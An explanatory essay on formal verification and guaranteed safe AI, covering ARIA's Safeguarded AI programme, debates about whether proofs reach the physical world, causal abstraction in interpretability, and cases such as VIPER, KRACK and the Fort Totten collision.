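Jeannin and colleagues compared ACAS X's computer-optimised table of advice with a simple model of two aircraft and their pilots. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking much more general AI systems in a similar way, using a model of whatever the system can affect. Other researchers build simple models of neural networks themselves to find out what they compute.

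### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

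Without a world model, people could verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. "No action injures anyone" is a statement about outcomes, so proving it requires a model of each action's effects. The system's neural network can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output before anyone acts on it.

The definition also requires the world model to include every potential effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to over-approximate those effects. In other words, the world model should be a sound abstraction of the system's surroundings.

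Suppose an AI system schedules power stations, and supply must never fall below demand. The world model might allow demand at 6 p.m. to be anything from 30 to 34 gigawatts. A schedule would then pass if it supplied 35 gigawatts but fail if it supplied 33, even if actual demand would have been 31. A model that allowed any level of demand would also be sound, but no schedule could pass. If real demand reached 36 gigawatts, the original model would be unsound and the approved 35-gigawatt schedule would cause a blackout.

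Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if people managed to build them:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have written |
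| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 amounts to using the model in which anything can happen. It suits properties that depend only on the system itself, such as whether a program returns a sorted list, but it is useless for the power stations.

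Level 4 demands the most of abstraction. Let f give the probabilities of the concrete model's next state, let g do the same for the abstract model, and let a relate each concrete state to the abstract states that can represent it. The abstraction is sound if

f followed by a ≤ a followed by g.

The abstracted result of any concrete step must be one that the abstract model allows from the corresponding starting point. This is the step condition of a forward simulation, extended to probabilities.

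Such models could be layered, just as scientists describe a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms and atoms as elementary particles. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense, and suggest combining approximate models of the different layers. But approximation errors add up from layer to layer, as they did for the robot, so the top model would have to allow for all of them. The specification would also have to keep the AI system within conditions where current physics is known to be accurate.

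Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model should list a range of things each person might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier should check every one, since nobody expects to derive human behaviour from physics. The ACAS X model takes this approach by allowing pilots to climb at any rate above the minimum. A single system could combine a strong model of its own machinery with a weaker one of its social effects.

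Dalrymple and colleagues argue, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex for such guarantees, that a guarantee can account for the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But this bound falls quickly as n grows, as in the earlier example of collision probabilities.

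They also argue that an AI system capable of carrying out dangerous plans reliably would have to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. But a usable world model requires much more. A dangerous system needs to get only one plan right, while a sound world model has to cover everything relevant that could happen, in a form people can audit. Their remaining reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down.

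### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple applied these ideas as director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. The programme was to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain.

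In November 2025 ARIA abandoned part of this plan. It was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the work, but general-purpose models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected and seemed likely to gain the necessary abilities anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls thinking that ARIA would probably choose no team. ARIA decided to broaden its mathematical tools instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating them was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

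Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, set out the revised programme in May 2026 as its new director. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that £18 million originally meant for training specialised models has gone to the tools, and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

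The new starting point makes world models of open settings less urgent, though neither reason for the change was a failed attempt to build one. The lowest-level model for a firewall can describe software and a processor, as seL4's does, without describing how people behave. The programme's theorists still want a common language for models that mix software, continuous motion, chance and neural networks.

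Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". AI agents wrote most of the xv6 proof, which already fits this description. The programme therefore funds tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions, as well as monitors that check whether observations still fit the model.

### Whether anyone can build the world model

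In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that a world model doesn't solve the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit." Someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) compares the proposal with what engineers have achieved so far. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that its landing software had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none comes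 with a proof that it won't crash.

Other advocates of formal verification had proposed Dickson's main example, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a whole human body, perhaps for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating it would also require detailed measurements of their starting state.

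Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. Similarly, showing that a virus can't infect people doesn't require simulating a body. It would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell, which would require modeling only a tiny patch of membrane at a time. Because this test relies on an over-approximation, it would also reject some useful sequences, such as certain gene therapies.

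This answers the demand for a full simulation well, but it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson points out that someone could also use gene editing to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A model of viruses entering cells omits that route, so it could be a sound abstraction for proving "this virus can't infect anyone" but not "this sequence can't hurt anyone". Ammann acknowledges that the membrane test is beyond current abilities.

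Another of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers modeled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat some human players. The example shows that a simple model can be useful, but it isn't evidence that people can build sound models, because nobody had proved a bound on this one's error.

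Ammann relies on run-time monitors that switch to a safer controller when the model turns out to be wrong. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while the world fits the model, and monitors like ModelPlex check whether it does.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Ammann doesn't propose the method for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Electricity demand is a favourable case because the choices of millions of customers largely average out. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, and to the dangers of AI in general when asked why it matters. The main disagreement is therefore about how much of the danger people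 can deal with by securing such domains. Ammann thinks they can deal with a lot of it, since these domains include the software that runs critical infrastructure.

Hatfield-Dodds has also bet one of the proposal's authors $10,000 to $1,000 on a much smaller problem. For the author to win, someone must produce a mechanical lock, a formal proof that nobody can pick it, and at least three physical copies by the end of 2026. The lock must then survive expert attempts to pick it.

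### Language models that write abstractions

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write many of the world models. Banihashemi and colleagues tested a simpler version of this task with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it a planning domain, which lists an agent's possible actions with their conditions and effects, and asked for a simpler domain suited to a stated purpose. For example, "enter username" and "enter password" might become a single action, "log in".

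They ran each of 35 examples five times, and human experts scored how many of the necessary changes were correct. The scores below are averages over the examples in each category.

| What the abstract domain leaves out | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A detail, such as the view from a hotel room | 10 | 99.7% |
| The choice between alternative actions | 8 | 97% |
| The separate steps of a sequence | 11 | 80% |
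| The choice between alternative sequences | 6 | 61% |

The second score fell to 91% when the prompt contained no complete worked example. One common mistake was merging actions that should have stayed separate. When asked to simplify a food delivery, for example, GPT-4o sometimes combined collecting the order and handing it over into one action. A domain with only that action has no state in which the robot is carrying the food, so nobody can use it to check what happens between pickup and handover.

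Newer models would probably score higher. But nobody proved that any of these abstractions was sound, and GPT-4o didn't have to supply the mapping between the two domains that a soundness proof requires. Its explanations of its choices sometimes contradicted the domain it had written. The Event-B system described earlier is a better pattern for world models, because its language model has to write the gluing invariant and a separate prover checks it.

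### Causal abstraction

Counterexample-guided refinement can replace a neural network with a smaller one whose outputs cover the original's, but people can't interpret the smaller one either. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who study what networks compute internally, would prefer a short algorithm. *Causal abstraction* defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave the basic definition in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks.

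To add 27 and 64 by the school method, we first add the ones digits to get 11, then write 1 and carry 1. The tens digits add up to 8, and the carry makes 9, so the answer is 91. An *intervention* changes a value partway through a calculation and lets the rest continue. For example, forcing the carry to be 0 changes the answer to 81. In a neural network, an intervention sets the values of some neurons partway through the computation.

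Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, state the definition as follows. Let τ translate states of the network N into states of the algorithm A, and let ω translate interventions. A is an abstraction of N if τ reaches every state of A and, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(N after i) = A after ω(i).

In a *constructive* abstraction, each variable of the algorithm, such as the carry, has its own group of neurons. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so Geiger and colleagues allow an invertible function, the *alignment map*, to transform a layer's values first. Each variable then has its own group of transformed values.

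The translation τ resembles a refinement mapping. An auditor of a refinement proof can ignore how the mapping treats hidden state, because the proof supports a claim about observable behaviour. Causal abstraction, however, supports a claim about what happens inside the network, and that claim consists of how τ maps the hidden state. A misleading τ can therefore make the conclusion worthless even when the inputs and outputs match perfectly.

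Researchers commonly use *distributed alignment search* to find an alignment map. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains, the search uses pairs of runs to learn a rotation that gives each variable its own part of the space of neuron values. For instance, 18 + 11 needs no carry, so researchers copy the supposed carry from that run into the run for 27 + 64. The test succeeds if the network then answers 81 instead of 91. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies causal abstraction to Meta's language model Llama and concludes that the model uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

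The result is usually the percentage of tests on new pairs that succeed. This is closer to conformance testing than to a refinement proof, because even a 100% success rate doesn't cover untested pairs.

### When any network matches any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that the definition becomes empty if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can,
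- different inputs always produce different values in every layer,
- every output is reachable from some setting of each layer,
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's order of steps, and
- the network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the same task is then an abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that copy values from other runs, because the alignment map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. A layer's values identify the input, so the map can calculate the carry from them even if the network never uses one. After an intervention, the map can pick values that make the rest of the network give the required answer.

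The experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. In one task, a language model is told that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name the recipient, Juana. Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but with a flexible alignment map, the researchers matched an algorithm for the task to models of every size. The match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights.

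With rotations alone, the match improved as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. Restricting the map to rotations therefore makes a match somewhat informative again, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a stricter map may miss a real mechanism and a looser one may show a mechanism that isn't there.

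Another proposed restriction is that the translation must be learnable. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that every network implements every algorithm if translations are unrestricted, but note that some of the necessary maps can't be learned in practice. In one of Sutter and colleagues' tests, even the flexible map did no better than chance. But learnability alone is too weak a condition, because the maps for the random language models were learned and worked on new examples. A useful control is to run the same search on a random network. If it finds an equally good match there, the match in the trained network isn't evidence of what training taught it.

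### Linear maps can mislead too

Linear alignment maps can also make a model appear to follow a rule that it doesn't. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model appear to follow a false rule of English, that a man "is" but a woman "are". The model stores the subject's gender along one direction in the space of neuron values, and another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can link the two directions, so that copying the "gender" value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man pushes the model towards "are", as the false rule predicts.

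A suitable linear map provably exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. The map rotates the difference between the two groups of inputs towards the controlling direction and magnifies it as needed. A limit on magnification, like the one in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), should rule out some of these false matches, but it can't rule out all of them, because a similar theorem with stricter conditions holds for rotations, which magnify nothing.

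The same thing happened with an algorithm that researchers had considered plausible. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Rotations had not revealed a carry in it, but a slightly more flexible linear map seemed to. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that supposedly held the carry, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model could add without them. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence against the supposed carry but not proof.

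## Whether a proof can reach the physical world

Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone still has to show that world models match reality. Computer scientists and philosophers had already argued about this problem in the 1980s, when researchers were starting to prove small operating systems and compilers correct and the United States was planning a computer-controlled missile defence.

### Models and machines

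On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen, and it was reflecting the station's radar signals. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asks whether a correctness proof would have prevented the false alarm. Nobody had attempted one, but Smith thinks it would have made no difference, for these reasons:

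1. People write a program and its specification in terms of a model of the world.
2. A correctness proof shows that the program meets the specification.
3. Nothing in the proof shows that the model fits the world.
4. Every model leaves things out, and some of them may matter.

Designers who hadn't thought of the moon would have left it out of both the program and the specification, and the program could still have met the specification. Smith therefore wants to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". Simulations don't test the model against the world either, because they run on the same model. Smith puts more trust in long experience of a program in its real setting, but nobody could get that experience for a missile defence without a nuclear war.

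The specification may also fail to match what people want. In Smith's example, a program has to find two numbers whose product is C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. If the programmer forbids 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argues that verification can't be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program, in Fetzer's sense, makes a physical machine do things, and what the machine does depends on physical causes. People can learn about those causes only from experience, which never gives certainty.

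That conclusion is about certainty, and it's compatible with proved programs being extremely reliable. Smith, whose conclusion is about safety, asks whether "we could all sleep more easily at night" if every program that controlled nuclear weapons had a proof, and answers no. That answer requires a further premise, that the errors a proof removes add little to the danger compared with the errors it can't remove. Smith's examples fit this premise. In one false alert, a faulty chip put random digits into the count of incoming missiles, and in another, an operator loaded a training tape that simulated an attack. But a few incidents chosen to illustrate the point can't show what share of the danger comes from ordinary programming mistakes.

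### The VIPER chip

VIPER was a 32-bit processor that a British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. Its promoters advertised "a proof that the chip conforms" to a formal specification. Cohn, who had done the machine-checked proofs about VIPER at the University of Cambridge, objected to such claims in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989). Cohn argued that no one can prove anything about a chip or about its designers' intentions. People can only observe and measure a chip. A proof connects two descriptions, and neither has a provable link to the thing it describes.

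The advertisements were also wrong about the descriptions. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, examined each link for NASA:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Effects of each instruction → phases of carrying it out | Machine-checked proof with over a million steps |
| Effects of each instruction → registers, arithmetic unit and their connections | Unfinished proof |
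| Registers, arithmetic unit and connections → logic gates | Simulation with over 6,000 test patterns, which nobody had proved to cover every case |

The finished proof was large, but it did not cover everything the chip did. According to Cohn, both descriptions used the same formula for the arithmetic unit, and the proof never evaluated it. The proof would therefore have succeeded whatever arithmetic the processor did. The top-level description also left out resetting and memory time-outs, so no proof based on it could show that the chip handled them properly.

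The errors that Cohn's work exposed were in the models. In one description, the processor checked the legality of the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched. An earlier proof by hand had not exposed this error. The real chips didn't have the fault, apparently because their manufacturers had worked from different design documents. Cohn also swapped the names of two lines when turning a diagram into formulas, derived plausible results from the incorrect formulas, and found the mistake only later, during an unsystematic inspection.

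Cohn concluded, more practically than Smith or Fetzer, that anyone who calls a device "verified" should state which descriptions the proof connects, which behaviours those descriptions omit and what the proof assumes. Cohn guessed that proofs at such an abstract level still added little to the reliability of real systems, but saw this as a reason for more research.

John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, accepted in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report that nobody can strictly claim to have proved a physical device correct. The designers had put almost as much effort into protecting the chip against breakdowns as into getting the design right.

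However, most of VIPER's problems came from missing or unfinished proofs between descriptions, and better proofs can fix those problems. The Silver processor, for example, has a complete proof down to its Verilog circuit, but Cohn's point about the device applies to it as much as to VIPER.

### Whether proof needs certainty

Fetzer's article provoked angry letters. Ten computer scientists complained that he had misrepresented their goals (Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*). They denied that program verification was meant to provide an absolute guarantee. Bevier, Young and a colleague, from the group that built the CLI stack, wrote that they wanted to make highly accurate predictions, as physical scientists do.

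The logician Jon Barwise gave the fullest version of this reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), which treats verification as a branch of applied mathematics. All applied mathematics depends on the model being close enough to the world for its theorems to correspond to facts. People can rarely prove that it is, but they can have good evidence from successful predictions or from knowing how something works. Barwise thinks the evidence is better than usual for computers, because people designed them and understand them well.

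Barwise accepts that claims about machines aren't mathematically certain, but denies that proving things about programs is therefore futile. That seems right. By Fetzer's standard, an engineer's calculation that a bridge will stand would also be futile, since steel is as physical as a processor. Fetzer later replied to a critic that his article had allowed for verification as applied mathematics. If so, the remaining dispute was over whether anyone had promised more than applied mathematics can provide.

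*Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012) quotes a passage in which Tony Hoare looks forward to predicting a program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Hoare accepts that the electronics may break down, but he expects people first to establish the correctness of the program, compiler and hardware "with mathematical certainty". That is possible in principle if "hardware" means the design, but Cohn and Fetzer are right that it is impossible if "hardware" means the physical device.

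Barwise agrees with Smith on a different question, whether the whole system does its job in the world. Proving that would also require a model of the surroundings and the users, including what they believe and how well they can handle a mouse. Barwise writes that modelling a computer is "a piece of cake" by comparison. His reply works well for claims about a computer, but it doesn't show that people can model an air traffic control system and everything around it well enough.

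*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) defends verification with examples from physics. Theorems can be derived from Newton's laws even though the laws are not certain. They fail for electrons and black holes but are accurate enough to land people on the moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that a proof makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4 don't claim this, and they still test the code that their proofs assume to be correct, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface does what they intended.

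Paulson's reply shows that a proof can be worth doing without giving certainty, but he compares computer models to Newton's laws, and most are less thoroughly tested. Many people have tested Newton's laws over three centuries, while only one company may have tested its model of a new sensor. Paulson also explains why tests can't replace proofs. After a short drive, an experienced motorist can predict how a car will handle a steep hill. But a car that behaved like a computer might drive well and then explode because exactly 26 leaves had blown underneath it. A proof can cover that case only if the model represents the leaves.

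### Programs and running code

In *Program and Code* (2022), Hähnle objects to Fetzer's use of the word "program". Hähnle reserves it for a mathematical object and calls what runs on a machine "code". Code depends on memory chips, connections and even radiation, and Hähnle agrees that nobody can verify it. Hähnle uses the term "Fetzer's fallacy" for the conclusion that nobody can verify programs either.

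This criticism is partly about words. Fetzer allows proofs about algorithms and uses "program" for roughly what Hähnle calls code, so the two agree on much of what people can and can't prove. Hähnle's more important claim is that the gap between program and code is small in practice, because compilers and other tools introduce very few errors and computers detect and correct many hardware faults. This empirical claim is fair for everyday use, but the hundreds of bugs that Csmith found in GCC and LLVM show that it isn't safe to assume for every program.

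Hähnle also shows that a program's meaning depends on the model someone chooses for it. A Java procedure that adds one to a 32-bit integer i returns a number larger than i unless i is the largest such integer, 2³¹ − 1, in which case it returns −2³¹. Most verification tools can treat Java's integers as unbounded, which makes proofs easier. With that setting, a tool can prove that the result is always larger than i, even though that is false of the running code.

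Hähnle holds that the right model depends on the application. If the numbers never come near the limit, ordinary integers will do. This answers Fetzer but supports Smith, because someone has to know how people will use the program before choosing a model, and the proof can't check that knowledge. Hähnle adds that reports of fatal software failures are surprisingly rare, and that many involve misunderstandings about the application rather than programming errors.

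### Whether a specification needs a model

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, rejects Smith's first premise, that people always design programs in terms of a model. A model aircraft in a wind tunnel is a separate object that resembles the real aircraft in some ways and differs in others, whereas the statement "This basket holds five eggs" describes the basket itself. Leaving out the colour of the eggs doesn't make the statement less accurate. Ladkin finds no argument for Smith's claim that every abstraction does some "violence" to its subject.

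Ladkin adapts George Berkeley's objection to John Locke that people who perceived only ideas of objects could never tell whether the ideas resembled the objects. Similarly, designers who knew the world only through models could never tell whether a model fitted the world. Since they sometimes can tell, they must have some direct access to the world, so they could sometimes describe it directly in a specification, without a model.

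Ladkin is right that leaving something out need not distort the rest. The abstract railway model has no signals or axles, but "at most one train is in the section" is still true or false of the real track. But "each passing axle adds exactly one to the count" also describes the world directly, and it may be false, so people have to observe the sensor to find out. Smith's third premise therefore survives if we drop the word "model" and say that a proof shows what follows from a description but can't show that the description is true.

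Ladkin suggests adding "or the hardware is faulty" to specifications to protect them from breakdowns. For the railway, this gives "either a sensor is faulty or at most one train is in the section". If "faulty" means any departure from what the proof assumes, the proof guarantees the statement, but passengers still don't know how likely a collision is. If it means something a technician could find, such as a broken wire, the proof no longer guarantees the statement, because a sensor in good condition might miss an axle for a reason nobody had considered. The radar at Thule wasn't broken when it picked up the moon. The addition is still useful for finding the cause of a failure, since people can use it to decide when to call a hardware engineer instead of a programmer.

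Some specifications avoid the problem. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that if a specification is true whatever happens, one step of logic proves that a real, running program meets it. This refutes the claim that no such proof is ever possible, but a broken machine would also meet that specification. Programs that do pure mathematics are a better example. People can state exactly what they want from a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, as Smith more or less grants, but they still have to trust the processor.

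Ladkin answers Smith's question about sleeping more easily with "I sure would." Ladkin takes "proven correct" to mean that the systems really would do what they should, while Smith means only that the programs meet their specifications. But Ladkin's answer is reasonable even in Smith's sense, because removing one cause of failure makes an accident less likely, unless people respond by testing less or trusting the system more. Smith also calls a proof "added insurance" to real-life experience, which is hard to reconcile with an outright no.

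### KRACK

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, the phone and the network's access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens announced KRACK, an attack that let someone within radio range decrypt traffic. The attack didn't contradict the proof, because the attacker never learned the key.

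When the phone receives the third message, it installs the key and starts encrypting with it. If the access point doesn't get the fourth message, it sends the third one again. Many devices then installed the same key a second time and reset their packet counter. An attacker could cause this by blocking the fourth message.

WPA2 uses the key and the packet number to produce a stream of bits, and flips each bit of the message where the stream has a 1. If the packet number repeats, so does the stream. Suppose the stream is 0110:

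| | Message | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| First packet, whose contents the attacker can guess | 1010 | 1100 |
| Later packet with the same number | 0011 | 0101 |

The attacker compares 1010 with 1100 and sees that the second and third bits have flipped, so the stream is 0110. Flipping the same bits of 0101 gives the secret message, 0011.

The proof's model left out when devices install keys, so it couldn't express the rule that they must not reset the packet number while using the same key. A refinement proof between a phone's software and that model might still have succeeded, because reinstalling a key would have been a hidden step. This supports Smith's fourth premise, that models leave out things that matter.

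However, KRACK doesn't show that proofs fail when applied to the physical world, because key installation and packet numbers are as easy to describe mathematically as the four messages. Manufacturers changed their software so that devices wouldn't reinstall a key already in use. In 2020, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a proof that covers both the handshake and the encryption of the corrected protocol.

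### The Fort Totten collision

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. No proof about the control logic could have ruled out the cause. The accident wasn't a failure of verification, though, because no formal proof was involved.

The line used track circuits to detect trains. A transmitter sends an electrical signal along the rails to a receiver. When a train is present, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and keep the signal from reaching the receiver, so the system treats that stretch of track as occupied. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the collision and found that the circuit's electronics had produced a false signal, which reached the receiver without going through the rails. The receiver processed it as the real signal, so the system treated the track under the stopped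 train as empty and sent the next train a command to keep going.

The railway example depends on a similar assumption, that its sensors never miss an axle. For the Washington line, the assumption would be that the receiver gets a signal only when the track is empty. Someone might have proved from this that the system never sends a train into an occupied stretch. The proof would have been valid, but the trains would still have collided because the assumption was false.

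Smith's third premise applies fully here, since only observation could show whether the circuit detected trains. But observation could have revealed the fault in time. The circuit had been failing to detect trains since workers replaced one of its components, five days before the collision. The transit authority's engineers had developed a better test for such failures after near-collisions in 2005, and the Safety Board named the authority's failure to use it throughout the system as part of the probable cause. A formal model would have put the assumption in writing, but someone would still have had to test each circuit and retest it after every repair.

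## Whether refinement only moves trust to the lowest-level model

A proof about the control logic could not have prevented the Fort Totten collision, because the fault was in a circuit that any such proof would have assumed to work. Cases like this suggest a general argument against refinement proofs:

1. Every proof is about a model, not about the physical system.
2. A hierarchy of refinement proofs leaves its lowest-level model unproved.
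3. That model is as doubtful as the simple model would have been if people had trusted it directly.
4. So the proofs gain nothing.

Premise 1 is the part of Smith's and Fetzer's case that still holds. Premise 2 is also true, because if someone proves that an even more detailed model refines the lowest one, the new model becomes the lowest. But neither premise concerns how likely the lowest-level model is to be wrong. The argument depends on premise 3, which may or may not be true for a given kind of system.

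### What the proof adds

Premise 3 seems at first to overstate the value of proofs. A detailed model contains more claims than a simple one, so it can be wrong in more ways. And if the simple model holds whenever the lowest-level one does, the simple model must be at least as likely to be right.

Before the proof, nobody knows that the simple model holds whenever the lowest-level one does. For example, anyone who directly trusted the simple description of what the xv6 kernel's console may show would also have been trusting the kernel's code and a compiler. While proving the kernel correct, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in it, including some that could crash the kernel. After the proof, people no longer have to trust the code, and any evidence for the processor model also supports the simple description.

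They found only one bug in the official RISC-V model, which is about three times as long as the kernel. But this comparison makes the model look too reliable, because a proof may not expose a behaviour that the model leaves out. To judge premise 3, we need to know how well people have tested such models.

### An invented sum

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that the specification is wrong, including the mapping that gives it meaning. There is also a 5% chance of a mistake in the steps between the specification and the lowest-level model, such as the program and the compiler, and a 1% chance that the lowest-level model is wrong. The chance of at least one of these errors is at most their sum, 7%, whether or not the errors are independent.

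A refinement proof replaces the 5% with the chance that the proof tools accepted a false proof, say 0.1%.

| What may be wrong | Without a proof | With a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and mapping | 1% | 1% |
| Steps in between | 5% | 0.1% |
| Lowest-level model | 1% | 1% |
| Upper bound on the total | 7% | 2.1% |

Further proof of the steps between the models can't lower the bound much, since even perfect tools would reduce it only to 2%. Halving the doubt about the lowest-level model would reduce it to 1.6%.

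Trusting the simple model directly would mean accepting a 6% chance of error from the middle and lowest levels together. Premise 3 would therefore be true if the proof relied on a lowest-level model with a 5.9% chance of being wrong, because the tools add the other 0.1%. This could happen if the proof needed a new formal model that nobody had tested.

If the lowest level has a 30% chance of being wrong with or without the proof, the proof lowers the bound from 36% to 31.1%. This is the same reduction as before, 4.9 percentage points, so the proof still helps. But most of the doubt remains, and people would do better to work on the lowest level first.

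### Testing an instruction set

Some low-level models are much easier to test than the systems built on them. The effect of an instruction usually depends on a few registers and memory locations, so testers can run it on a real processor with chosen values and compare the result with the model's. A kernel is harder to test because its next step may depend on everything that has happened since it started. A refinement proof lets people use evidence about single instructions to support a claim about the whole kernel.

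*Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes how Arm, which designs processors, tested the model of its instruction set. Over five years, a team turned Arm's documentation into a model that a computer can execute. The team then ran the model on the test programs that Arm uses to check new processors. The tests for the 64-bit version alone included more than 11,000 programs and executed over 2.5 billion instructions. The model passed every test of ordinary instructions and at least 98% of the tests in each category of system features, such as memory protection. Arm also used a model checker to compare the model with the designs of five processors under development.

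Many people use the same instruction set, so evidence about it accumulates. Compiler writers, chip designers and verification teams used to copy parts of Arm's documents into their own notations, so if one group found a mistake, the others might never hear of it. With a shared model, everyone benefits from each correction, which Reid calls a "virtuous cycle". A later talk, *How can you trust formally verified software?* (Reid 2017), advises people to test the specifications they depend on and make sure those specifications have several uses.

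Instruction sets are also relatively stable, while the processors that implement them evolve rapidly, as Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues point out in *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (2019). Old tests can therefore remain relevant for years. But new versions aren't entirely compatible with old ones, and different product lines follow different rules. For example, some instructions that use the stack pointer have a definite effect on Arm's application processors but an unpredictable one on its microcontrollers, so a proof that used the application-processor model for a microcontroller would be unsound.

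CompCert's proof assumes that a processor's division instruction works, but its developers would have to prove correct any division steps they built into the compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé call this "somewhat paradoxical", though one justification is that the hardware has probably had far more testing. Testing doesn't guarantee correctness, and they mention that several releases of Berkeley SoftFloat, a widely used arithmetic library, had faulty square-root functions.

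### Errors that survive testing

Low-level models can be very large, and Reid warns that large specifications are as likely to contain errors as large programs. The documents for Arm's application processors and microcontrollers, for example, run to over 6,000 pages, with 1,570 instruction encodings and more than 50,000 lines of pseudocode.

Agreement between several descriptions can also mislead. In one case, Arm's English text contradicted the pseudocode. A test originally followed the pseudocode, but Arm's reference simulator followed the English text, so someone changed the test to match the simulator. The text, simulator and test then agreed, but all three were wrong. The team discovered this only when the executable model failed the test and they asked the architects what they had intended.

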